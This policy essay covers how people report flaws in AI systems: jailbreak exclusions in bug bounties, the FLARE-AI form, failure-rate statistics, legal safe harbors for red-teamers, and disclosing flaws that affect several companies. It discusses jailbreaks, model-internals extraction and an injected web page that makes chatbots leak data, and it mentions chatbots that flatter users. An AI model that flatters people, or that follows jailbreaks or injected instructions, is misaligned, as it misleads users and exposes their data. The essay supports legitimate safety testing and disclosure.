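Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounty since it extended the program to generative AI in October 2023. Google (2023) also excluded reports of answers to harmful questions when the same information was already available online. The dedicated AI bounty it launched two years later still excluded jailbreaks, along with "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

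In the anniversary post, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks:

- They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess.
- It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and the bounty goes to whoever reports a problem first.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and complete protection may be infeasible.

The point about sessions makes sense for ordinary security bugs, where the concern is an attacker reaching someone else's account. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, because the person in the session is the attacker and the victims may never have used the product.

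Duplicate reports are a problem, as the rush of $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON showed. The judges there responded by paying only for evidence of a more general failure. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that near-identical reports could flood their system too, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Much of the difficulty comes from prizes, because a company that owes money to the first reporter has to decide exactly which reports are the same. With an unpaid channel, it can group similar reports and start on the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an unpaid channel at Anthropic, open to anyone who finds a jailbreak that gets cyberattack help from its Claude Fable 5 model.

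Developers may not be able to block a whole class of jailbreaks at once, but that is a poor reason not to want reports of them. Slow repairs are a reason to think carefully about when to publish.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) give a more practical argument in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They tell people to report unsafe content to Google through the feedback tool inside the product, because it records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behavior and carry out long-term training across the whole model. Google says its staff sometimes can't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. The staff may be doing something wrong, the reporter may be mistaken, or the behavior may appear once in a hundred attempts.

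When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tool, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgment and couldn't track what happened next. A separate form for illegal content carried a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action. A better form could also collect the technical details, since developers asked FLARE-AI's designers for automatic links to the session where the problem occurred.

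Google has strong reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify the lack of a proper place to report one. Google showed some flexibility in its anniversary post, which described plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems, partly to learn how to measure their impact and recognize duplicates.

### Four cases

The narrow view works worst for a jailbreak that affects several companies' models. A report sent through one company's feedback button doesn't reach the others, and the button doesn't collect the method, which is the important information. The broad view easily covers this case. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is more awkward here, because each developer would compare the jailbreak with its own model card. The same input could be a flaw in four products and expected behavior in a fifth whose developer promised no safeguards,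 even though that developer's customers would still want to know about it.

Bias is harder to identify from a single answer. If a hiring tool rejects one qualified applicant from an ethnic minority, the applicant can't tell whether the tool is biased or just made an ordinary mistake. Showing bias takes many comparable applications, which a button attached to a single answer can't collect. A broad system can accept the complaint, but the developer can still reply that the tool is within its normal error rate. The panel proposed by Cattell and colleagues would be most useful in these cases. It would still have to decide how large a difference matters, and Cattell and colleagues accept that it might not officially recognize a difference within industry norms.

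A reasonable rule for hallucinated facts would send single errors to the feedback button and accept a flaw report once someone can show a pattern in a particular use. The narrow view is at its most convincing on hallucinations. Google's AI bounty doesn't cover them, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports, and for a single wrong date in a biography this is surely right. Such mistakes are well known, the feedback button records roughly what the developer needs, and a security team that investigated each one would have little time for other work. But a chatbot that regularly invents court cases when lawyers ask for precedents would merit a flaw report, because lawyers rely on the answers and may not notice the errors before a judge does. The policy researcher's finding at DEF CON was of this kind.

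Flattery is a problem for both views. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a mediocre business plan is brilliant. The harm to that user may be trivial, but the same behavior across millions of conversations could lead many people into bad decisions. Academic researchers raised this problem with FLARE-AI's designers, who replaced the form's single severity scale with separate ratings for individuals and for society. The feedback button is especially unsuitable here, since a person who enjoys the compliment has no reason to complain. A broad form only partly solves the problem, because an outside reporter sees a few conversations and has to guess at the rest. The rating for society may therefore be little more than an opinion. The developer can check how often its model flatters people, so the most useful thing a report could do is prompt that check.

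A broad scope for reports works better than a narrow one in three of these cases, but only if the recipient is willing to investigate. Bounties can still be limited to a much narrower list of flaws.

### Child sexual abuse material

Even people who favor the broadest scope make an exception for child sexual abuse material. A researcher who finds that an image generator produces dangerous content would normally attach an example, since more evidence usually makes a flaw report better. But possessing an example of this material, or sending it to the developer, may be a strict-liability offense, meaning a crime even if the researcher only wants to help. The law may apply to synthetic images as well as real ones.

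Most reporting systems gave people little warning of this. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems and credited only the AI Incident Database with guidance on the subject, although they note that Google's program directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

The child safety organizations that FLARE-AI's designers consulted wanted evidence to go to bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation. The designers agreed to keep it out of the ordinary form. Developers wanted several safeguards against mistakes, including a warning as soon as a user chose a relevant category and a final confirmation that the user had attached nothing illegal.

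In an early version of the form, the warning appeared only when a person selected "sexualization", but someone might instead classify the same problem as harm to children or a violation of human rights. The designers extended the warning to those categories, and the form now also asks about this material at the start.

FLARE-AI blocks even reports without images or prompts, so a developer won't learn through it that a model is producing this material. As a compromise, some experts had suggested that the form record the model's name and the fact that someone had raised this risk, with no space for a description.

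## What a flaw report should contain

Developers told Longpre and colleagues during the FLARE-AI consultation that they need to know which model and version a reporter was using, whether a setting such as extended thinking was on, and how the reporter reached the model. Someone reporting a flaw in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might have used it through Anthropic's website, through its API (the interface that other programs use) or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Most existing forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box.

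Security researchers told the same designers that a long form with many required questions would discourage people from reporting. The work also multiplies when a flaw affects many companies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher warning a dozen organizations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Most choices about what a report should contain therefore depend on how to divide the work between the reporter and the recipients.

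### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues counted the fields in 12 reporting systems and checked which of nearly 30 kinds of information each collects. The systems include the developers' own forms; MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems; 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws; and AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies that independent researchers built.

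| System | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure | Shares or coordinates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Google AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No | No | No |
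| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No | No | Yes |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and nine have a route to public disclosure. Eight have some process for sharing reports with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

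The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form covers 11 kinds with 7 fields, presumably because one open question can cover several. The AI Incident Database has 19 fields but covers only 9 kinds, and MITRE ATLAS has almost twice as many fields as the OECD framework but covers slightly less. These counts don't measure the quality of the answers, and a reporter given one large text box may leave out much of what the developer wanted. Still, they suggest that designers could shorten some forms without losing much.

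Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, because this affects which reports they handle first. Only CERT/CC and Google ask for this information, and even the longest form omits it.

Most of the counts date from July to September 2025, so some of the forms may have changed since.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

A reporter using FLARE-AI goes through eight steps, starting with three yes/no questions:

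- Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

A yes to the last question ends the ordinary report. The other two answers determine which of four types of report the person is making. If harm has already happened, the report concerns a real-world incident, or a security incident if an attacker could be involved. If it hasn't, the report concerns a vulnerability when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard when there is no attacker to worry about. (Longpre and colleagues name the four types without matching them to the answers, but this seems the natural reading.)

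In the second step, the reporter gives contact details and chooses the affected system. That choice brings up the developer's usage policies, so the reporter can see which rule the behavior may have broken. Other questions appear only when relevant. Someone who says that no attacker could use the flaw isn't asked about attackers, and someone who selects psychological harm gets narrower options such as harassment, each with a definition.

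A flaw report has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The full path has up to 30 fields. Elsewhere, Longpre and colleagues say six to eight fields are required, perhaps because some answers lead to more required questions. Contact details are optional, so the identifier is presumably something other than a name or an email address.

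In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and can choose organizations to send it to. By default, FLARE-AI's servers keep no copy. The file comes in JSON, a text format that stores information as labeled values, or in JSON-LD, which adds links that define the labels and connect entries such as a model's name to other data sources. The operators of incident databases asked for this because it lets them import reports automatically. Longpre and colleagues also built converters for other organizations' formats, including CERT/CC's. They acknowledge that large companies will connect their systems more easily than small ones.

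ETSI, the European standards body, has begun publishing its own machine-readable format. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) defines a short JSON record that an organization can use to announce that it holds AI incident data and to specify where the data is and who may access it. Another part of the standard covers the incident reports themselves and follows the OECD's structure. ETSI planned a separate part for security because its drafters found that people working on AI safety and people working on AI security needed different information. FLARE-AI collects both kinds through one form, so someone will probably have to write a converter between the two formats.

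### A sample report

Longpre and colleagues include an example report, dated September 2025, about a person who recovered confidential details of the internal design of OpenAI's models. Its main entries, in plain words, are:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground), GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Description | What the reporter recovered, from which models and how accurately |
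| Opening questions | Harm: yes. Possible malicious use: yes. Child sexual abuse material: no |
| Report type | Malicious use; real-world incident |
| Severity | High |
| Prevalence | Uncommon |
| Specific harm | Loss of privacy, through exposure of proprietary information |
| Affected groups | Developers; organizations |
| Policy violation | An implicit expectation that the model's internals stay secret, and possibly the terms of service on reverse engineering |
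| Reporter | An email address, with the reporter listed as an independent observer |
| Access needed | The ability to query the model from outside |
| Method of discovery | Testing |
| Evidence | Steps to reproduce the result, with code in supplementary materials |
| Disclosure plan | Intends to disclose within 1 to 30 days, to OpenAI and a general flaw database |

With this report, OpenAI's engineers could try to repeat the result, and they would know that they might have less than a month before other people learned of it. The policy entry shows why the definition of a flaw includes implicit policies, since the reporter wasn't sure any written rule covered the problem.

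Some of the sample report's entries would make it hard to sort or find, though. Developers had asked for a way to tell whether a problem arose through the API, in a playground (a page for trying out models) or in another company's product, but the sample's system field combines ChatGPT, the API and the playground in one option. Software that sorts reports by system therefore can't identify this as an API report, although a person can learn that from the evidence. The description's most precise results concern two other OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The system field doesn't mention them, so searching that field for either one would miss the report.

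The report type is also odd. Two yes answers should presumably produce a security incident report, but the sample has two labels, and "malicious use" isn't one of the four types. Whether harm had occurred is debatable too, since the reporter found the flaw by testing. A yes is defensible if a policy violation is enough, as it is in FLARE-AI's definition of an incident. Another reporter could reasonably have answered no and filed a different type of report about the same flaw.

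This is only an illustration, and the designers could easily correct most of these problems. But reports from hurried users will probably contain more mismatches than an example in the designers' own paper, so recipients will still have to read the description.

### Six disagreements

Longpre and colleagues describe six disagreements that came up during the consultation, starting with the length of the form. They made most questions optional and visually highlighted some of these to encourage people to answer them. Of the 14 design changes they document in response to the experts' comments, none removed a question, and at least five gave reporters more to fill in, such as their country or a description of each uploaded file. The form therefore includes most of the questions recipients wanted, but how well it works depends on how many reporters choose to answer the optional ones.

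Recipients also wanted answers from fixed lists, which software can sort, while reporters worried that a new kind of problem wouldn't fit any list. The form has fixed lists and lets reporters add details in their own words. Its list of harms comes from AIAAIC, and its list of flaws comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of security risks. In an early version, people chose the kinds of impact at the end. The designers moved this question ahead of the written description so that it would guide what people wrote. This probably makes the descriptions more complete, although a person who has just chosen from a list may try to make an unusual problem fit it.

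Lists don't help when the reporter can't know the answer. One part of the form covers the cause of the flaw, and academic researchers doubted that an outsider could tell whether it was the training data, user feedback or the developer's hidden instructions to the model. They suggested making such questions optional and asking for a best guess. Coordination bodies wanted this part to match the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software weakness. That would help security teams but make the questions even harder for most other people.

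The designers tried to accommodate both experts and everyday users by putting plain-language labels first and technical terms in parentheses, with definitions that appear when the user points at a term. Coordination bodies found the phrase "real-world" ambiguous for separating actual harm from possible harm, so the designers changed the question to whether harm has already happened, though the old phrase remains in the name of one of the four report types. They also added "potential" to the label "policy violations," which probably matters most to people who already worry that a report could get them into trouble.

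The same worry explains why some people want to report anonymously. The early version required contact information, while the final version makes it optional and explains how it helps with follow-up questions. A person who leaves no contact details can't get the kind of feedback that helped participants improve their reports at DEF CON. Longpre and Appel had recommended a better arrangement in 2025, in which people can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. All developers that want anonymous reports should offer this.

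Another disagreement was over how to handle sensitive cases, which need specialists. FLARE-AI receives all reports in one place and suggests a team to handle each one, such as security, privacy or user support. The separate severity ratings for individuals and for society should help that team decide what to do, because a leaked medical record, for example, can be a disaster for one patient but have little effect on anyone else.

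The last disagreement was over whether each company should have a separate form. In FLARE-AI's single form, a reporter can select several systems or say that the system is unknown, but academic researchers found this confusing for flaws that affect many models. For example, someone who has tested a jailbreak on two models and suspects that it works on ten would understate the problem by selecting only the two, but would claim more than they know by selecting all ten. The researchers suggested a separate field for how widespread the flaw is across companies. Longpre and colleagues accept that no single form can collect everything each recipient needs and some recipients will have to ask follow-up questions.

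### How often the behavior occurs

A report about a model's answers should state how often the bad answer appears. Longpre and Appel recommend including statistics on this for a relevant set of prompts.

A researcher suspects that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a common medicine. She writes 200 questions of the kind patients ask and asks the chatbot each one once. It recommends a dangerous dose 6 times, a rate of 3%. Given the size of the sample, the true rate for such questions is probably between about 1.4% and 6.4%.

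If she sends the developer just one of the six bad answers, an engineer might try 20 similar questions. At a 3% failure rate, there is a 54% chance that all 20 answers will be fine, and the engineer may close the report as impossible to reproduce. If the report includes the rate, the engineer knows to run a larger test. With 100 questions, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 5%.

The rate also helps the developer judge the scale of the problem. If patients ask a million such questions a month, 3% means 30,000 dangerous answers. After attempting a fix, the developer can run the same 200 questions again. A fall from six bad answers to one would be encouraging but could be luck, so a careful developer would test more.

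The usefulness of the percentage depends on how the researcher chose her questions. If she had tried thousands of wordings and kept only the 200 that worked worst, we could learn little from her 3% about ordinary patients. McGregor and colleagues make this point about the single-prompt jailbreaks at DEF CON, which could have come from a systematic flaw or from the way the person searched. When the judges checked the event's record of prompts and answers, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. A good report should therefore include all the prompts and answers, and explain how the reporter chose the prompts and decided which answers were bad.

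That last part was hard to do at DEF CON. Participants couldn't label an answer "safe" or "unsafe" within the software, so they had to explain their judgments in the written report. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most powerful improvement they could make. They supplied some automatic scoring tools, but these caused more confusion than benefit. They also wanted a report template, because the judges spent so much time explaining what a good report looked like.

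A low success rate is a poor reason to give a dangerous jailbreak low priority. A patient usually asks about a dose once, but an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

FLARE-AI makes both statistics and the steps for reproducing a flaw optional. The sample report describes the prevalence as "uncommon", which one person might use for 1% and another for 20%. It makes sense not to require numbers from ordinary users, who may have had only one bad conversation, but a researcher who claims to have found a pattern should supply them. Ordinary users can help more by supplying a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs and run the larger test.

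### Early use and the risk of a flood

Longpre and colleagues report no completion times from the prototype sessions and no comparison with another form, so it is unclear whether six required questions will attract more reports than CERT/CC's 13, or make triage faster. A useful test would be to give half of a group of researchers FLARE-AI and the other half a developer's own form, then count how many reports from each half the recipients had to send back for more information.

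There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used the form since its launch in July 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* gives no numbers, but it describes a connection between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. CERT/CC experts will review incoming reports before deciding whether to contact developers. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage.

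If reporting becomes easier, recipients may get more reports than they can handle. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, warns that projects like this one can be flooded with reports, many of them not serious. Software companies already have this problem. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple limited how many bugs each researcher could report after AI-generated submissions about nonexistent vulnerabilities clogged its review process. The limit then stopped Bynario, an Italian startup, from reporting an apparently serious flaw in macOS, though Apple later contacted the company.

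Some bounty platforms are responding with checks on the sender. According to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. The company began requiring researchers to verify their identities that same quarter. One cryptocurrency project now makes people destroy a digital token for each report they want considered for a bounty. These measures make it harder to report anonymously or casually, both of which FLARE-AI's designers wanted to allow. FLARE-AI pays nothing for reports, so people have less reason to send it junk.

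Recipients will do better with evidence they can check themselves, such as a session identifier that matches a conversation in the developer's logs, than with more required questions. Extra questions probably wouldn't keep out junk reports, because a language model can fill in 30 fields in seconds and invent the steps for reproducing the flaw.

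## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

A thorough report on a jailbreak includes every prompt the researcher tried, so it is also a record of her breaking the developer's rules. In 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others forbade users from getting around a model's safeguards, even to test them. Longpre and Appel warn that common bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" can also discourage people from looking for flaws. A script that sends a chatbot 200 questions about medicine doses might count as automatic data collection.

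### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty for testing an AI system is an account ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports known cases of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". He opened two more accounts to finish the work and lost those too, along with the subscription fees. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes another case, in which researchers could run only a small experiment on Baidu's chatbot Ernie, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks.

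A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if those projects need the same account. This risk helps explain why so much of the early testing used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

People who test AI systems may also be sued. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US computer-misuse law, lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that a model's safeguards are such a measure. Both laws can also carry criminal penalties. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry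 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for racial bias, for instance, may not count as security research.

The evidence of bans is stronger than the evidence that fear of lawsuits stops AI research. The 2024 paper relies on its authors' experience and conversations with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who never started research. The Copyright Office found no specific example in the paper of anyone abandoning research because of section 1201. The fear is still plausible, because many software researchers reported a similar one in NTIA's survey.

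### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed two separate promises, because a company that agrees not to sue a researcher can still close her account.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to bring DMCA claims for bypassing its safeguards, to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and to waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbor, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offers an appeal when it does, and reinstates anyone it penalized for good-faith work. It also promises not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. In return, the researcher tests only the systems in scope, promptly reports what she finds, and respects an agreed embargo. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies.

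The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because the company has to tell a researcher from an attacker, often while the test is running. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse traced to their API keys, much as the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Or the company could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process. Advance approval is safer for the company, but an independent artist like Southen may have no institution to vouch for him. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that companies might pick only a few partners or leave out their critics.

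In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the researchers who wrote the draft still found the scope ambiguous. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, then took the idea to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo published in June 2024.

By 2025, Longpre and Appel were asking each developer to publish rules of engagement for testers, with a liability exception for anyone who follows them. The developer would not take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke the rules. Such rules are more useful to a researcher than a general promise to protect "good faith" because she can check her plan against them before she starts. For example, they might allow automated prompts but forbid opening other users' conversations.

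### HackerOne's text, clause by clause

HackerOne (2026) turned these ideas into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it announced on January 20. Any company that runs a program on HackerOne's platform can adopt the text. HackerOne names the June 2024 memo and the 2025 position paper, which its staff helped write, among the recommendations it followed.

The first clause of HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith AI research "authorized activity", which matters because claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on whether the access was authorized. The research must also be "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher who publishes a flaw without telling the company probably gets no protection. It is less clear whether the statement protects someone who tests a model and finds nothing to report.

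The company also grants a limited exemption from its terms of service, lifting any restriction that would interfere with the research. This removes one reason for closing an account, but the company doesn't promise to keep accounts open, hear appeals or reinstate anyone. Most of the 2024 proposal's technical safe harbor is therefore missing.

The company then agrees not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing the system's technological protections. This covers the DMCA claim that someone who jailbreaks a model might fear.

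The clause on claims by other people is weaker than the phrase "supporting researchers" in HackerOne's announcement suggests. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will, on request, "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. A letter saying so could help in court, but the company doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer or cover any damages. The clause in the 2024 proposal had almost the same wording.

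HackerOne's definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's. The department protects access "solely" for finding or fixing a security flaw or vulnerability, while HackerOne drops "solely" and adds any "unintended outcome", which would include a biased answer. The researcher must still design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Demanding payment before handing over the findings, or reverse engineering a system to build a competing product, may fall outside the definition.

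Finally, the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, companies must also opt in to the AI version separately, while the older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for new programs. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which products are in scope, so a company could display the badge while leaving its most important model out of the program.

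### Testing a chatbot built on someone else's model

Suppose an insurance company's website has a claims chatbot built on another company's model. A researcher finds that an oddly worded request makes the chatbot approve a claim it should reject, and she wants to know how often this works. The insurer has adopted HackerOne's safe harbor, but the model's developer hasn't.

The insurer can authorize the researcher to test the website, its instructions to the model and the connection to its claims records, because it runs these itself. But each of her prompts also goes to the developer's model, and under HackerOne's text, adopters can't authorize research on third-party AI systems. The insurer might argue that it controls the chatbot as a whole, including the way it uses the model. That reading is reasonable because the text doesn't define control, but the developer hasn't agreed to it. If the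 developer noticed a stream of suspicious prompts, it might suspend the insurer's account, and every customer would lose the chatbot. The developer could also, in theory, accuse the researcher of accessing its model without authorization.

Permission from the developer alone would also leave a researcher partly exposed. HackerOne told the Copyright Office in 2024 that the owner of an AI system may welcome testing when the companies that deploy it have not agreed to any. To be fully covered, the researcher therefore needs permission from both the developer and the deploying company. Developers could make this much easier by writing contracts that let business customers authorize tests within limits.

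Reporting the flaw creates a further risk, because the insurer may need to send the researcher's findings to the developer. GitHub's software bounty program handles this well. It shares the substance of a report with another affected company only after telling the researcher and getting that company to commit not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. The insurer could do the same, but a promise obtained after the test doesn't help a researcher who is deciding whether to begin.

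### Objections to a voluntary promise

Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that protection under a safe harbor depends on what a person did, which a court or the company can examine afterwards. Someone who steals customer records and sells them has broken the rules, even if he claims to be a researcher. This reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a person posing as a researcher could get instructions for a weapon long before anyone reviewed his account. Requiring approval in advance therefore seems worth the delay for the most dangerous tests.

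A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't bind prosecutors, because a company can waive only its own claims. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even for a test. The 2024 paper recommends that governments issue guidelines for this kind of research and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

Researchers, for their part, worry that the company will decide for itself who acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. HackerOne tells companies to seek agreement with the researcher instead of deciding alone, and to look to best practices if the two sides can't agree. But this guidance isn't in the statement that companies adopt, and if the two sides interpret the best practices differently, only a court can settle the dispute. An independent panel, like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed for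 disagreements about what counts as a flaw, could settle such disputes faster.

A company may also want to withdraw protection later. HackerOne says it may not do so retroactively, and only HackerOne's staff can switch off the AI safe harbor once a program has adopted it. But the wording of the safe harbor statement leaves a gap. If a researcher tests a system in March and the program closes in April, a report she sends in May doesn't arrive "while this program is active". The guidance suggests she should keep her protection, but the statement suggests she would not.

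A law requiring developers to offer safe harbors would be harder to withdraw than a voluntary policy. The 2025 position paper recommends such a requirement, according to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

### The Copyright Office's refusal

Supporters of AI testing had already sought a smaller change to the law. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201, and good-faith security research has one. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a group of academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, argued for a broader version that would cover AI "trustworthiness". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.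 The opponents included the organizations responsible for copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption would cover disc players that contain AI.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended refusing the exemption. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records, the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full. She agreed that the research was valuable but concluded that section 1201 probably doesn't forbid it. She considered three things that researchers said they did:

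- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The researcher still logs in with valid details, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even when the user has no permission.
- **Getting around limits on the number of requests.** Researchers often do this by waiting longer between requests, which is closer to obeying the limit than evading it.
- **Jailbreaking.** A safeguard doesn't work like a password, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass through it, and the system doesn't appear to process a jailbreak prompt differently from any other.

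The Register also found that an exemption wouldn't remove the main obstacle, the companies' control over who uses their systems. She cited the 2024 safe harbor paper, submitted by the exemption's supporters, which states that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions.

Although the Office refused the exemption, it thought jailbreak prompts probably didn't violate section 1201. The Register worried that an exemption would wrongly imply that similar research without one was illegal. But she considered only generative AI systems that people use online, and only the techniques presented to her. A researcher who hacked into a login system could still face a claim. The decision also doesn't change the CFAA or the terms of service.

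NTIA, the agency that ran the software consultation, agreed with most of this analysis but supported an exemption. It thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions does circumvent a technological measure, and a court could agree.

Another triennial review of section 1201 exemptions has begun. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported in April 2026 that GitHub was asking developers which section 1201 issues to prioritize. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on October 28 that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. The exemption for security research, listed in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, should therefore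 continue until 2030.

The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026. Its overview doesn't list all ten, so it is unclear whether AI research is among them. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need examples of specific studies that section 1201 prevented. More reports of bans probably won't persuade the Register, since she has already attributed those to the companies' own rules.

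### State AI bills

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states and found no safe harbor in them for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. None of the bills regulates researchers or makes them liable for anything. When Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, read the bills in August, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

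Disclose.io is an advocate, and its reading mainly concerns people who use AI models to test other systems rather than the models themselves. For example, a tester might ask a model to analyze a scan of a client's network. Disclose.io argues that the bills could make this work harder by requiring large developers to plan for cyberattacks. Michigan's bill covers attacks "assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't distinguish a criminal from a tester with a signed contract, so a developer that wants to show it is reducing the risk may refuse to help either.

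Disclose.io calls this effect an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills that name cyberattacks also concern disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorized test comes close to those thresholds. The review is therefore good evidence that the bills lack a safe harbor, but only weak evidence that they will discourage research.

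A researcher testing an insurer's chatbot may use another company's model to write the attacks. If that model refuses to help, her test may end there. Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond the access granted, so the definition excludes authorized tests. The researcher would still need to know whether the insurer's authorization was enough.

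## Getting one report to everyone it affects

A researcher with permission to test one insurer's chatbot may find that her attack also works on the chatbots of five other companies. A flaw found in one AI system is transferable if it is likely to be present in others. Longpre and Appel say that transferable flaws are common among similar general-purpose systems, but that many researchers tell only one developer, or nobody. If a researcher tells only one developer, that developer can fix its own model, but its competitors' users remain exposed.

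It is also hard to know which companies are affected. Many companies build well-known products on someone else's model without telling the public, so an outsider can't list everyone who would need the report.

### Sixty answers instead of six

Suppose an attack hidden in a web page has already made three companies' chatbots leak private data. The person who discovered it wants to tell the three developers, the two main US coordinators and two public databases. Longpre and colleagues counted the required fields on each form. Anthropic's form has 5, Google's has 8 or 9, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 4, CERT/CC's has 13, CISA's has 18 to 20, the AI Vulnerability Database's has 6 and the AI Incident Database's has 7. In total, the reporter has to give 61 to 64 answers, compared with 6 on FLARE-AI's shared form.

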